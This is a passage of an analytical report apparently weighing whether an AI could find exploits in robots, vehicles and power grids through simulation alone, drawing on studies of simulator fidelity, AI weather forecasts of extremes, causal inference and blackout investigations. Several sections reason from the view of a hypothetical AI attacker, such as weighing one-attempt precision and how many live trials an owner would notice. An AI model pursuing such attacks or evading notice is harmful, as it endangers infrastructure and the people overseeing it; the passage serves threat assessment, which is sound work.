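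The mapping covers peer-reviewed work, so it may leave out failed attempts and industrial practice. Song, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine people who develop or test automated driving at nine companies in six countries for *In the Driver's Seat*. One interviewee said that developers rarely publish results that outsiders can compare, so the best private simulators may be more accurate than the published evidence suggests.

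The interviewees still reported that results from simulation do not always carry over to vehicles. They choose a simulator to suit each test, because one that is adequate for testing a car's planning may be unsuitable for testing how it perceives its surroundings. This agrees with the experiments on the small car. One interviewee found that dangerous scenarios produced by AI or by an optimising search can become unrealistic. None of the interviewees described an established way of deciding when scenarios are realistic enough.

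Companies move tests into simulation where they can because physical testing is expensive, slow and sometimes dangerous. They keep physical tests for problems such as communication delays and hardware faults. One tester also described serious failures that appeared only occasionally in real vehicles and were hard to reproduce even there. Song and colleagues relied on what people told them and found seven of their nine interviewees through existing contacts, so their findings may not be typical of the industry.

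### Predicting failures from images and video

Some recent methods predict failures without a conventional physics simulator. *Predictive Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) examines which changes in a robot arm's surroundings would make it fail at picking up objects. Red teaming means looking for a system's weaknesses as an opponent would. The study covered twelve changes, including different lighting, a different table height and a person standing close by. An image generator edited photographs of the workspace to show each change. A program then used the control policy's internal representation to measure how much the edited photographs differed from those in the policy's training data. It predicted a lower success rate when more of the photographs differed greatly.

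The researchers checked the predictions for two policies in more than 500 real trials. Both policies succeeded about 65 per cent of the time in normal conditions. Across the twelve changes, the predicted success rates were off by an average of 10 percentage points for one policy and 19 for the other. The program also ranked the changes fairly well, with correlations of 0.8 and 0.7 between the predicted and real rankings. It correctly predicted that one policy would do much worse with a different table height than with a person nearby. Changing the height by a few centimetres cut that policy's success rate to about 10 per cent, while the person made little difference.

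Some of the error may be due to chance, since about 20 trials per condition give only a rough estimate of the real success rate. The bigger limitation is that Majumdar and colleagues chose the twelve changes themselves. The experiment shows that the program can rank suspected weaknesses, which is easier than finding ones nobody suspects. The program also needs the policy, its training images and its normal success rate, and it can't predict the effect of changes that don't show up on camera, such as making an object heavier.

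Even so, the predictions were accurate enough to improve the robot. The team collected about an hour of new demonstrations in each of the three conditions the program had ranked worst for one policy. After further training, that policy succeeded two to seven times as often in those conditions.

*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025) uses a video generator as the simulator. The team, at Google DeepMind, further trained Veo 2, a text-to-video model, on robot data. Given a picture of a scene and a series of robot movements, the resulting model generates what the robot's four cameras would record. The model has learned from video how scenes usually change, so nobody has to build virtual objects or write equations for friction.

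The team compared its predictions with more than 1,600 real trials, using eight versions of a control policy and five tasks for a two-armed robot. In familiar scenes, the model ranked the eight versions accurately. It also predicted which kinds of change would most harm the best version's performance. For example, it correctly predicted that having to pick up an unfamiliar object would cause more trouble than a soft toy placed nearby. But its predicted success rates were lower than the real ones, so some of the failures it predicted must have been false alarms. A simulator can therefore rank policies accurately and still be a poor guide to whether a particular attempt will fail.

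The team also used the model to look for dangerous behaviour in edited scenes containing hazards. In one generated video, a robot told to grab a block quickly touched a person's hand. In another, a robot told to close a laptop did so with scissors still on it. When the team recreated the scenes with real props, the robot behaved in the same ways. Both failures depended mainly on how the policy responded to an image, and the simulation used the real policy, so the accuracy of the model's physics mattered less than it would for a failure such as a cup slipping.

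These examples show that a learned simulator can reveal a real failure before anyone has seen it happen. But Choromanski and colleagues do not report how many predicted dangers did not recur, so the precision is unknown. Each test lasted only eight seconds. The model also made errors when simulating contact, especially with small objects, and sometimes made an object appear from nowhere. Veo 2 dates from 2024, so newer video models may make fewer of these errors.

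### One attempt or many

A machine's owner mainly needs high recall and can openly check any false alarms on the machine, while an attacker with a single attempt mainly needs high precision.

At the rover study's error rates, how much simulation helps depends on the number of attempts. If 1 candidate in 1,000 works, a random candidate flagged by the simulator has a 0.8 per cent chance of success, so simulation is very little help to someone with one attempt. Someone who can keep trying would need about 91 live trials to have an even chance of finding a candidate that works, compared with about 690 without the simulator. That is a large reduction, but 91 trials would still give the owner many chances to notice.

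An attacker could also improve the odds by choosing carefully which simulated failures to try. In the rover study, the disturbances that worked soonest in simulation tended to work soonest in reality, so how strongly a disturbance works in simulation helps somewhat to predict how well it will work on the real machine. Fremont and colleagues suggest that tests whose results vary little between repeated simulations are more likely to produce the same results on the track. None of these studies measured how much such choices would raise precision when real failures are rare.

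The testers also had access that many attackers would lack. They had the real control software in all of these experiments, and Majumdar and colleagues had its training data as well. Both groups that tested cars had a carefully measured copy of the surroundings. The rover study had no such copy and still had high precision, though most disturbances in its sample worked. An outsider who had to guess how the software behaves would probably get more false alarms.

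For some targets, an outsider could start with almost the same simulator as the testers. The self-driving car in California used Apollo, an open-source driving program, and the team published its digital twin of the track for anyone to download. But even with that simulator, one of the two simulated failures the team tried on the track recurred in only two of four runs.

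## Effects that simulators omit and conditions they were never tested in

The designers of a machine usually have a simulator too, and they use it to find and fix weaknesses. The weaknesses that remain are therefore more likely to depend on something the designers' simulator leaves out. An attacker who builds a simulator from the same textbooks and measurements will probably leave it out as well. This is the main argument against the third premise, that the simulator includes the effects the exploit depends on.

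The argument assumes that the designers searched thoroughly. Suppose the delivery robot starts with 100 weaknesses, of which 80 can be found in its maker's simulator and 20 depend on effects the simulator omits. If the maker finds and fixes 76 of the 80, 24 weaknesses remain, and an attacker with the same simulator can find at most 4 of them. If the maker fixes only 20 of the 80, 80 weaknesses remain, and the attacker can find up to 60. A faster computer would therefore help the attacker a great deal if the maker had searched carelessly, but very little if the maker had been thorough.

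Many makers are probably closer to the careless one, because searching costs money and a complex machine has far more possible situations than anyone can check. Simulating enough pedestrians was sufficient to reveal the indecision in the self-driving software that Fremont and colleagues tested, without any new physics.

An attacker could also build a better simulator than the designers did. An AI that knows optics might make the virtual floor glossy even if the robot's maker never thought of it. But it could also add dust, reflections from windows, worn tyres and many other details, and each one slows the simulation and requires a measurement, such as how glossy the real floor is.

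### A circuit that used effects missing from its diagram

A well-known experiment with a computer chip shows how much a search can find outside the usual description of a system. Adrian Thompson's *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, presented in 1996, describes a search for a circuit that could tell a slow electrical signal from a fast one. The chip's cells can be connected and programmed in many ways, and the search could use 100 of them. Engineers normally describe such cells as logic gates, which take in ones and zeros and output a one or a zero.

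The task was hard because the circuit had no clock or outside parts for measuring time. The slow signal repeated 1,000 times a second and the fast one 10,000 times, but each cell reacted within a few billionths of a second. Thompson's program began with 50 random circuits and evolved them over 5,000 generations, much as Sims evolved his virtual swimmers. It tested every circuit on the real chip for about five seconds, so the experiment took two to three weeks. By about generation 4,100, the best circuit made no visible mistakes.

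The circuit did not use the gates as logic gates. On the way to the solution, it produced voltages that Thompson thought "would seem utterly absurd to a digital designer". He then traced the wiring and found that only about half of the cells had any path to the output. When he held cells at a fixed value, one at a time, the circuit worked less well for some cells that had no such path. He suspected that these cells affected their neighbours through some very local physical interaction.

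A simulator based on the logic diagram would have predicted that these cells made no difference, so no search in that simulator could have found the circuit. The scoring also had to use information that the digital description leaves out. Earlier attempts failed when Thompson scored only whether the output counted as a one or a zero, and the search succeeded when he measured the output voltage over time.

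Thompson's search ran about 250,000 physical trials and found effects that a simple simulator would miss. A more detailed simulator might have found them too. Physicists understand semiconductors well, and someone could in principle simulate the voltages in all 100 cells. But they would need the electrical properties of that particular chip, and the simulation could take longer than five seconds per circuit. The experiment also doesn't show how common such effects are among real weaknesses, because Thompson was looking for a useful circuit and let the search use anything that worked.

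### Behaviour outside the intended design

Dullien's *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability* presents a theory, from computer security, of behaviour that a design leaves out. It distinguishes the machine a programmer intends from the computer that imitates it. The delivery robot's programmer may think of it as waiting, loading, driving or delivering. The robot's memory can hold far more combinations of ones and zeros than these four states require. Most of those combinations are what Dullien calls weird states, which match neither one of the four nor a normal step between them. A programming mistake can put the computer into a weird state, and it will keep running from there, although the design does not define what should happen next.

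Dullien compares two programs that do the same job and have the same intended design. He proves that one is secure even against an attacker who can corrupt the computer's memory once, and that the other is not. Simulating only the intended design could not reveal this difference, however long the search, but simulating the whole computer could, because it includes "weird states", which are arrangements of memory that the design leaves out. With software, this fuller model is often available, since anyone with the program can make an exact copy.

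Dullien's work also supports the view that many weaknesses go unfound because nobody has looked for them. He argues that a program's complexity helps the attacker, and that few programs are impossible to exploit if the attacker has enough time to prepare. A commentary in Communications of the ACM describes this as a change in how people explain exploits. They used to attribute an exploit to a programmer's error, and now attribute it to a property of the whole target, which can arise when several levels of a computer interact in ways their designers did not intend.

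Hardware also has flaws, which Dullien sets aside. A model of software normally assumes that memory keeps what the program puts there and that a calculation has no effect except its result. Real chips heat up, use power and have components packed closely together, so these assumptions sometimes fail. Even if the searcher has an exact copy of the program, such flaws will not appear on a simulated processor that obeys the assumptions perfectly.

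### What agreement with measurements can establish

A simulator can agree with every measurement so far and still omit something important. *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* (Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz, 1994) argues that nobody can validate a model of a natural system, because such a system is always open to outside influences and because different models can produce the same results. For example, a model of a river might predict a flood correctly because it overestimates both the rain and how much of it the soil absorbs, and the two errors cancel. Correct predictions therefore give a model only partial support.

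Other scientists disagreed. Rykiel (1996), in *Testing ecological models*, found published claims that validation was essential, that it was impossible, and that models could only be shown to be wrong. Part of the disagreement is about what validation means. NASA defines it for a stated use and range of conditions, so engineers can validate a model of the delivery robot for dry floors and normal speeds. Machines are also less open to outside influences than rivers, although a robot in a busy office is more open to them than a motor in a sealed case.

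The objection by Oreskes and colleagues becomes more serious when a search goes beyond the conditions in which the simulator has been checked, as a search for exploits is likely to do. Two models that make the same predictions for every normal drive may make completely different ones for a wet ramp, and records of normal drives can't show which model is right.

### Storms stronger than any in the training data

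Weather forecasting is an unusually good test of this problem because forecasters compare their predictions with the real weather every day. Traditional forecasting programs calculate the weather from the equations of atmospheric motion. Since 2022, AI models that learn from decades of past weather have matched or beaten these programs on most standard scores while running much faster. These models are simulators built almost entirely from recordings, so their performance in unfamiliar conditions is relevant to building a simulator from a target's past behaviour.

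Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, tested whether an AI model could predict storms stronger than any in its training data. They trained FourCastNet on weather from 1979 to 2015, and removed the strong tropical cyclones (Categories 3 to 5 on the five-point scale) from some versions of the data. They trained five copies on each of the five versions and tested all 25 on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

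| What the researchers removed from the training data | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Fairly good, though the storms were somewhat too weak |
| A quarter of the data at random, but no strong storms | About as good |
| All data with strong storms anywhere in the tropics, also a quarter | Storms stayed far too weak |
| Data with strong storms in one ocean basin only | Some skill at predicting strong storms in that basin |

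Removing data at random did little harm, so the failure came from the missing storms rather than the smaller quantity of data. The copies that had never seen a strong tropical storm rarely predicted one much stronger than the limit of their training data. When a forecast began with a storm already beyond that limit, they predicted it would weaken. A few forecasts reached Category 5 pressure, but only because the calculation had become unstable and was about to break down.

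The usual tests did not reveal this problem. The copies trained without strong storms predicted ordinary weather, weaker storms and even the paths of strong storms about as well as the others. Sun and colleagues note that when the model forecast a moderate hurricane instead of a devastating one, nothing in its output showed that the forecast was wrong. An AI that built a simulator from a machine's records and checked it against more records of the same kind could be similarly overconfident about forces or speeds the machine had never been subjected to.

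The results for single ocean basins are more encouraging for simulation. A model trained on strong storms in the Atlantic, but none in the western Pacific, could still predict some of the strong Pacific storms. For 3 of the 13 Pacific storms, it did about as well as the model trained on the full dataset. It could not learn to predict them from the deep storms of cooler latitudes, which can have equally low pressure but get their energy differently. Similarly, records of one delivery robot tipping over might help an AI predict when another would tip, while records of a lorry skidding might not.

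Sun and colleagues studied one fairly early AI model and one type of storm. They expected other AI models to have the same limitation because they learn in a similar way, but did not test them.

### The 2026 dispute over record-breaking weather

Later studies disagree on how well AI forecasts weather beyond past records. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 73 peer-reviewed studies and found that physics-based models still forecast record-breaking events better. The largest test it describes, by Zhang and colleagues, covered more than 160,000 local heat records in 2020, as well as cold and wind records. Three leading AI models were mostly more accurate than the physics-based forecast in ordinary conditions, but less accurate for the records at nearly all forecast lengths. The AI models predicted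 too few records and underestimated how extreme they would be, and their errors grew as the weather went further beyond the old record.

A plausible explanation is that equations of motion still apply when the temperature passes its historical maximum, while a pattern learned from past temperatures may not. Physics-based models also have this problem to some extent, because they approximate clouds and other small-scale processes. Messori and colleagues point out that an approximation that works well in most weather may work less well in extremes.

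Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, think the AI models in these tests also failed partly because they give a single forecast and learn to make it close to the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 38 or 42 degrees, and the old record is 41. A perfect forecast of the average is 40. If researchers examine only the record-breaking days, when the temperature reached 42, the forecast will look two degrees too cold, even though it correctly predicted the average.

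They therefore tested four newer AI systems that produce many possible forecasts instead of one. Over land in 2022, these systems beat the leading physics-based system on heat and cold records at almost every forecast length and for almost every margin by which the temperature broke the record. Their lead grew for more extreme heat records, partly because the physics-based system predicted too many of them, but shrank for more extreme wind records. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, also found that such systems were better at predicting record heat, and confirmed this with weather station measurements.

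The newer systems predict a tropical cyclone's position better than its strength. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, compared forecasts of 178 storms. The best AI system predicted position better than the physics-based system for about 90 per cent of the 41 storms from 2025 that they could score, but it still tended to underestimate the strongest winds.

These findings show that a simulator built from recordings can be useful beyond local records. But they don't contradict the experiment that removed strong storms from the training data. A temperature that is a record in one place may be common in another, and the cyclone models had all been trained on strong cyclones. Messori and colleagues describe a case from Dubai in 2024, when rain reached about twice the highest level in the training data for the region. Two AI models predicted it up to eight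 days ahead, and researchers think they had learned from similar weather elsewhere. An exploit that depends on behaviour nobody has recorded anywhere is more like the storms removed from training than the rain in Dubai.

Which model is better also depends on how much a false alarm matters. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) finds that the physics-based model predicts record-breaking weather much more often than the AI models tested. The physics-based model scores better when researchers count only events that happened, but usually scores worse when they penalise false alarms more heavily than misses. A city preparing for heatwaves may prefer the model that misses fewer of them, while an attacker with only one attempt may prefer the model that raises fewer false alarms.

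### Searching a model for events nobody has seen

A weather model can also produce extreme events that are absent from the historical record. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) started with Hurricane Fiona, which travelled north over the Atlantic in 2022. They repeatedly adjusted the starting conditions, using a weather model that can calculate how a small change in those conditions affects the later weather. This produced a version of Fiona that turned west, as Hurricane Sandy did in 2012, and had a central pressure more than 20 hectopascals lower than Sandy's. They found similar storms when they started from four other Atlantic hurricanes.

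This supports the counter-argument that a model can contain important possibilities that nobody has found yet. No forecaster had to see such a storm first, and emergency planners could use the results. But nobody can go back to 2022, make small changes to the real atmosphere and see whether the storm follows. We can't tell from the result alone whether the search found a real possibility or an error in the weather model. Planners can still prepare for a storm that is only plausible, but an attacker would need to know that the prediction was right.

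Researchers can partly make up for the lack of real cases by testing one simulator against another. *Paleoclimate Boundary Conditions as an Out-of-Sample Test for the Forced Response* (2026) uses the climate of 6,000 years ago as an unfamiliar case for an AI ocean model that imitates a slower physics-based one. The AI model reproduced the large-scale patterns and the seasons but was less accurate in the ocean's interior. Further training that improved its standard scores did not always improve its results on the ancient climate.

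*Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) points out that such tests show how closely the AI model matches the physics-based model, not how closely it matches the Earth. If the physics-based model omits something, an AI model that copies it perfectly will omit it too. The test conditions may also be familiar to the AI model. *Assessing the Robustness of Climate Foundation Models under No-Analog Distribution Shifts* (2026) notes that many AI climate models were trained on simulations that include future climates, so a test on those climates may partly measure memory. It warns that high accuracy on historical data can create "a false sense of security".

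### Why recordings may not show what a new action would do

Recordings can mislead even when they cover all the usual conditions, because an attacker plans to do something that the usual operators do not. In *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) distinguish three kinds of question about cause and effect: what usually happens together, what would happen if someone acted, and what would have happened if someone had acted differently.

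In the records from one of their examples, half of the patients received a medical treatment. Half of the treated patients recovered, and so did half of the untreated patients, so the treatment seems useless. The table shows two possible explanations of these records, each with four equally large groups of patients.

| Treated in the records | Recovered in the records | If everyone had treatment and it never works | If everyone had treatment and it works for some |
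|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Recover | Recover |
| Yes | No | Do not recover | Do not recover |
| No | Yes | Recover | Recover |
| No | No | Do not recover | Recover |
| Total who recover | 50 per cent | 50 per cent | 75 per cent |

In the last column, the treatment helps only patients who, for some unrecorded reason, never receive it. The records could not reveal this benefit, however many patients they covered. A doctor could discover it through an experiment that gives the treatment to people chosen at random.

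Bareinboim and colleagues prove that this situation is normal. Their causal hierarchy theorem states that, for almost every possible system, observations alone leave some questions about the effects of actions unanswered. "Almost every" means that a system drawn at random from any smooth distribution over the possibilities has zero probability of being an exception. More computing power or more data of the same kind would not answer these questions.

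*The Causal Description Gap* (2026) proves that, in a family of deliberately difficult systems, even unlimited observations omit information about the effects of actions, and that the amount omitted grows with the square of the number of variables. Ordinary machines may be much easier cases.

Suppose the delivery robot's software always slows it down before a ramp. The logs could contain a million safe trips without showing whether the robot would tip over at full speed. An AI that learned only from the logs might conclude that ramps are harmless. If it also knew the robot's weight, wheelbase and centre of gravity, it could use mechanics to calculate whether the robot would tip over.

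Bareinboim and colleagues say that their theorem does not make causal conclusions impossible, because a researcher can combine observations with knowledge of how the system works. When scientists know the mechanisms, as they do in Newtonian mechanics, they can simulate an action to find its result. The theorem is therefore a much stronger objection to a simulator that learns only from passive recordings than to one built from well-understood physics.

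Many recordings come from deliberate tests rather than passive observation. Engineers push machines to their limits before selling them, and scientists publish the results of experiments. Anyone who obtains these records has data about the actions people tried. The problem remains for actions that nobody tried because a rule, a safety device or common sense always prevented them, and these are often the actions that a search for exploits is meant to find.

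### Simulation in place of nuclear tests

The United States last carried out a nuclear test explosion in 1992. Since then, the weapons laboratories in its nuclear stockpile programme have relied on computer simulations to judge whether existing weapons remain safe and reliable. Each year they report to the government on whether they see a need to test again.

This is evidence that simulation can replace further tests of a complex physical system for decades, but the laboratories do not work by simulation alone. They have the results of more than 1,000 earlier US tests to check their models against, they inspect the weapons as they age, and they run physical experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion. An attacker studying somebody else's machine would rarely have anything comparable.

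The programme's main task is also easier than finding something new. It has to judge whether weapons with testing-era designs still work after gradual ageing and repair, so its simulations can stay fairly close to measured conditions. The further a design departs from those tested before 1992, the less useful the old results are for checking whether the simulator has left something out.

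## Digital twins of power grids and other infrastructure

Grid operators have much the same problem as the weapons laboratories, because they can't black out a region to test a simulator. But when a large blackout happens by accident, engineers can compare what their models predicted with what the grid did. These comparisons are valuable evidence on whether simulation can predict large-scale failures, because they involve real infrastructure and engineers with far better access to it than an outsider would have.

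### What makes a model a digital twin

The National Academies' *Foundational Research Gaps and Future Directions for Digital Twins* (2024), written by a US expert committee, defines a digital twin as a virtual model that mimics a particular system, updates itself with data from that system, makes predictions and informs decisions. Information has to flow both ways between the system and its twin. For example, a twin of the delivery robot might use sensor readings to predict that a wheel will start slipping by Friday. A technician would then change the wheel, and the twin would have to model the new one. Several experts told the committee that the term has no agreed definition, so a product sold as a digital twin may do much less than this.

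A stolen copy of a digital twin would lose accuracy over time. Without new data from the physical system, it would become an ordinary simulator of that system as it was on the day of the theft.

To build a twin, engineers usually combine physical equations with values estimated from measurements. Some of these values, such as a power line's resistance, change slowly, while others, such as the current in the line, change constantly. Engineers have to validate the twin, check that the program solves its equations correctly, and estimate how uncertain its predictions are. The National Academies committee says a twin may need continual validation, because the physical system, its sensors and the model all change. The system may also later enter states far from any the engineers considered when they first checked the model.

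*Use of PMUs for System Model Validation* (Allen and Kosterev, 2013) describes how engineers validate a model of a power grid. They choose a disturbance that instruments recorded, such as the sudden loss of a power station. They set up the model to match the grid's conditions just before the disturbance, simulate it and compare the results with the recordings. Without regular comparisons, errors that each seem insignificant can add up, and the model can drift away from the real grid.

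### What different grid models can predict

Researchers often use generic test grids that anyone can download, while operators have models of their own networks.

| Model | What it contains | What it can predict | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic public test grid | A simplified network with typical equipment | How a type of failure can develop | It does not represent the current state of any real grid |
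| Operator's planning model | The real network, with equipment data from plant owners | Whether the grid should survive chosen failures in assumed conditions | The data or the assumptions may be wrong |
| Operator's live model | The real network with current measurements | Whether the grid should survive the next failure | Equipment data may still be wrong, and conditions soon change |

*The Iberian Blackout* (2025) recreates the mechanism of the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal on a generic public test grid with 39 connection points, rather than on a model of the Iberian grid. This is good evidence that the mechanism is general and that a small model can help people understand it. It is much weaker evidence that someone could have predicted the blackout with such a model, because the researchers already knew which factors had combined to cause it.

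Operators depend on their own models for practical decisions. NASPI, a North American group that works on grid measurement, says models help companies decide what equipment to buy, where to put it and how to run it from second to second. If a power station does not behave as its model predicts, the grid can become less reliable.

### The 1996 blackout in western North America

On 10 August 1996, the power grid of western North America broke into four parts and about 7.5 million customers lost power. *Model Validation for the August 10, 1996 WSCC System Outage* (Kosterev, Taylor and Mittelstadt, 1999) replayed the event in the standard model of the grid, which used data that individual utilities had supplied. On the real grid, power had swung back and forth between regions in growing waves until the grid split, but in the simulation the swings died away and the grid remained stable.

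The engineers had given the model the actual sequence of events, so a poor search can't explain the wrong result. Anyone who had simulated the same sequence beforehand would have concluded that the grid could survive it. A faster computer would not have found the weakness because the model did not include it.

Kosterev and colleagues made five changes to the model before the simulation matched the recordings. They modelled a long-distance power line in more detail, added automatic controls that rebalance generation, slowed the response of large steam-powered generators, and added voltage controls at several hydroelectric plants. They also changed how the model represented customers' equipment, because air conditioners and irrigation pumps were using much of the power that day.

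The corrected model was accurate even about how fast the swings grew. The engineers' measurements imply that, midway through the event, each real swing was about 18 per cent larger than the last, and the simulated swings grew at the same rate. Just before the grid split, the real swings grew by about 62 per cent each time and the simulated ones by about 49 per cent.

This shows that a detailed simulator can reproduce a complicated regional failure, but only after engineers have learned from the failure what the simulator lacks. The fit is also less impressive than an equally accurate prediction would have been. Engineers made the first four changes to represent equipment they knew about, but they made the fifth because the simulated swings still died down too easily, so it may partly compensate for some other error. In a later presentation, Kosterev (2013) said that engineers could tune models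 of customers' equipment to reproduce past events, but that the models could predict future behaviour "only in principle, and not in detail".

The blackout led to better checks. *Model Validation Using Synchrophasor Data* (2015) reports that the region's grid council required power stations to undergo performance tests and update their models every five years.

### Solar, wind and battery plants

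Many newer plants are harder to model than the ones that caused trouble in 1996. A traditional power station has a heavy spinning generator, and much of its response to a disturbance follows from mechanics. Solar plants, batteries and most modern wind farms connect to the grid through power electronics. Their response depends heavily on software and on settings that technicians enter, and an engineer can't work out those settings from physics.

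NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, examined ten large disturbances since 2016 in which such plants unexpectedly reduced their output (NERC, 2025). The reductions totalled nearly 15,000 megawatts, roughly the output of 15 large nuclear reactors. *Essential Actions to Industry* (2025), an alert NERC issued the following month, reports that planning studies had not predicted these events and that NERC could not reproduce them in its own later studies. This is worse than in 1996, when engineers could reproduce the blackout once they had corrected the model.

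NERC also checked whether the settings that the owners of 150 plants reported for their real equipment matched those in the models of whole regional grids. For one on-off setting, 87 per cent matched, but for six numerical settings only 27 to 46 per cent did.

The errors often began with the owners. When owners reported the same six settings for their real equipment and their own models, the values matched in only 35 to 44 per cent of cases. Many owners did not have the information at hand and had to ask manufacturers or consultants. NERC also warned that software updates can reset equipment to its factory values, so a model that was accurate before an update may be wrong afterwards.

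These figures are strong evidence against the first premise, that existing data are enough to build a good simulator, at least for failures that depend on these settings. They do not measure how often a simulation would give the wrong answer, because some of the mismatches may be too small to matter and NERC did not simulate the effect of each one. Even an AI that stole the operators' own model would inherit its errors, and would need data from the plants themselves to correct them.

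The problem continued after NERC's alerts. *IBRWG Update* (2026), from ERCOT, which operates most of the Texas grid, summarises a report on four disturbances in the western grid in 2024. The main causes were still the equipment's settings rather than its capabilities. ERCOT also reports that in February 2026 the US energy regulator approved new standards for checking these models. The order behind those standards also covers small plants that matter only collectively, according to the Federal Register (2026). Future models should therefore be more accurate, though how much more will depend on whether owners keep their data up to date.

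### The Iberian blackout of April 2025

On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power in the most severe European blackout for more than 20 years. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), from the association of European grid operators, summarises the official investigation. A panel of 49 experts found that many factors interacted to cause a rapid rise in voltage, and power plants then disconnected one after another. It was the first blackout of this kind in Europe. The chair of ENTSO-E's board said nothing in the findings pointed to a cyber-attack, according to The Sun Malaysia's *Iberian blackout first known caused by excessive voltage, report says*.

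Planning checks before the blackout had found the Iberian grid secure, according to Power Peak Digest's *Spain-Portugal blackout 2025* (2025). The Spanish grid operator, Red Eléctrica (2025), reported that its daily calculations always assumed that every plant met its legal obligations, which may help explain that finding. But ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) found that some conventional plants did not provide the required voltage support, and that many protection settings either broke the rules or did not suit the grid's needs.

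Red Eléctrica has an interest in drawing attention to the plants' failings. *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), by the US research institute EPRI, was paid for by two power companies, Iberdrola and Endesa, and focuses more on how the grid was run. It notes that the number of generators scheduled to control voltage that day was the lowest of 2025. It also says that simulations used for planning are only as good as their models and need timely updates. Both sides identify problems that better equations alone would not have solved, because the planners also needed to know how the plants would really behave and to reassess the grid as conditions changed.

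Investigators had to do a great deal of work to establish what had happened. heise online's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal followed unusual fluctuations* reports that more than 75 experts worked on the first report, using over 300 gigabytes of data. Gouverneur's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal* says the panel struggled to get good data from several Spanish companies and still lacked some information when it published the first report. The panel began work in May 2025 and published its final report in March 2026.

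An official investigation needs more evidence than a rough forecast, because it has to establish the causes of a particular event. An AI could also analyse 300 gigabytes much faster than people can. But it could not analyse data that companies had not yet handed over, and the panel had legal backing.

### Why cascades are harder to predict than single failures

When a power line fails, the electricity takes other routes, and well-known equations describe how much extra each remaining line will carry. In a cascade, the extra load or a change in voltage makes other equipment disconnect, which puts more stress on the rest.

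Dangerous combinations of failures are hard to find partly because there are so many possible combinations. A grid with 10,000 components has about 50 million possible pairs of failures and about 167 billion groups of three. Engineers can check the failure of each component on its own but have to be selective about larger groups. A powerful AI with plenty of computing power would have a real advantage here, because simulation alone can reveal dangerous combinations that the grid model already represents.

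A cascade can also magnify small errors. Suppose that each disconnection causes *R* further disconnections on average. If *R* is below 1, the average total, including the first, is

$$1 + R + R^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-R}$$

| True value of *R* | Average number of disconnections |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 5 |
| 0.90 | 10 |
| 0.98 | 50 |

If a simulator estimates *R* as 0.90 when it is really 0.98, its error is only about 8 per cent, but it underestimates the average cascade fivefold. If *R* is 1 or more, the cascade may continue until it spreads across most of the grid. Real cascades are more complicated because *R* changes as equipment disconnects, but the example shows why a model can be quite accurate about each component and still be badly wrong about the size of a blackout.

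The values that determine *R* are often hard to find out. Many protective settings have no effect until a disturbance is large enough to trigger them, so years of ordinary measurements may not reveal an error. Recordings of past disturbances help, but only for the equipment those disturbances affected, and only if nobody has changed the settings since.

The grid also changes. In 2026, data centres cut their demand on PJM, a large grid in the eastern United States, by 3 gigawatts within seconds (Savalia, 2026, *3 GW Off PJM, Again*). A model built a few years earlier might have included few of these data centres, and its builders would have had little evidence of how they behave together. *Inadequate Inverter Performance and Modeling*, from the regional reliability organisation MRO, warns that data centres can destabilise a grid if they disconnect unexpectedly. In November, NERC and PJM sent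 the federal regulator separate proposals for new requirements (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*).

Operators also intervene while a problem is developing. On the morning of the Iberian blackout, they carried out more than 100 manual switching actions that affected voltage, according to EPRI. Control-room software typically rechecks a grid every five or ten minutes, so quick actions can leave its results out of date. ENTSO-E found that the operators' measures calmed oscillations before the blackout but also raised the voltage, which stayed within the permitted range at the time. To predict the blackout in detail that morning, a simulator would have had to predict these decisions too. An attacker would also have to predict how operators might respond to the attack itself.

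The public can have a similar effect on other infrastructure. London's Millennium Bridge, a footbridge over the Thames, swayed so much when it opened in June 2000 that it closed two days later. Pedestrians had adjusted their steps to a slight sideways movement and made it worse, which the design calculations had not allowed for. The engineering firm Arup measured the effect by having people walk on the bridge. It then installed devices to absorb the movement and tested them with a crowd of about 2,000 before the bridge reopened in 2002. The engineers understood the structure well, but they needed live trials to learn how people would respond to it.

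### What a coarse model can still reveal

Planners can make a grid safer without predicting every step of a cascade. In the example above, planners who know that *R* rises towards 1 on certain days can reduce the load on important lines or keep more generators running, even if nobody can tell which equipment would disconnect first. These measures protect against many possible cascades at once.

The history of both blackouts supports this approach. After 1996, utilities used the corrected model to decide how much power they could safely send between regions, and one utility also used it to help choose improvements to its network. In Spain, voltages had repeatedly exceeded their limits in the years before the blackout, and EPRI notes that the operator's plan for 2021 to 2026 already called for a minimum number of conventional generators to be running at all times. People therefore knew about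 the general weakness, even though the planning checks did not predict the collapse.

An AI could use coarse models in the same way and might find a general weakness that planners had missed. That's a good reason not to dismiss simulation just because it can't predict every detail. But an attacker with a single attempt can't rely on a danger that is merely plausible, even though planners can act on it, as with the simulated hurricanes.

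The post-mortems are also better evidence about recall than about precision. In 1996, in the disturbances that NERC studied, and in Spain, the real failure was worse than the models had predicted. Investigators have little reason to write a report when a model predicts a blackout that never happens, so we don't know how common such false alarms are. If grid models usually make a grid look too stable, a failure that appears even in the model may be quite likely to occur in reality. But a model may leave out operators who would step in and stop the failure.

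Accurately predicting a blackout would not mean predicting a lasting catastrophe. The April 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal lasted hours rather than weeks, and the rest of the European grid had no significant disturbance.

### Rehearsal in past attacks

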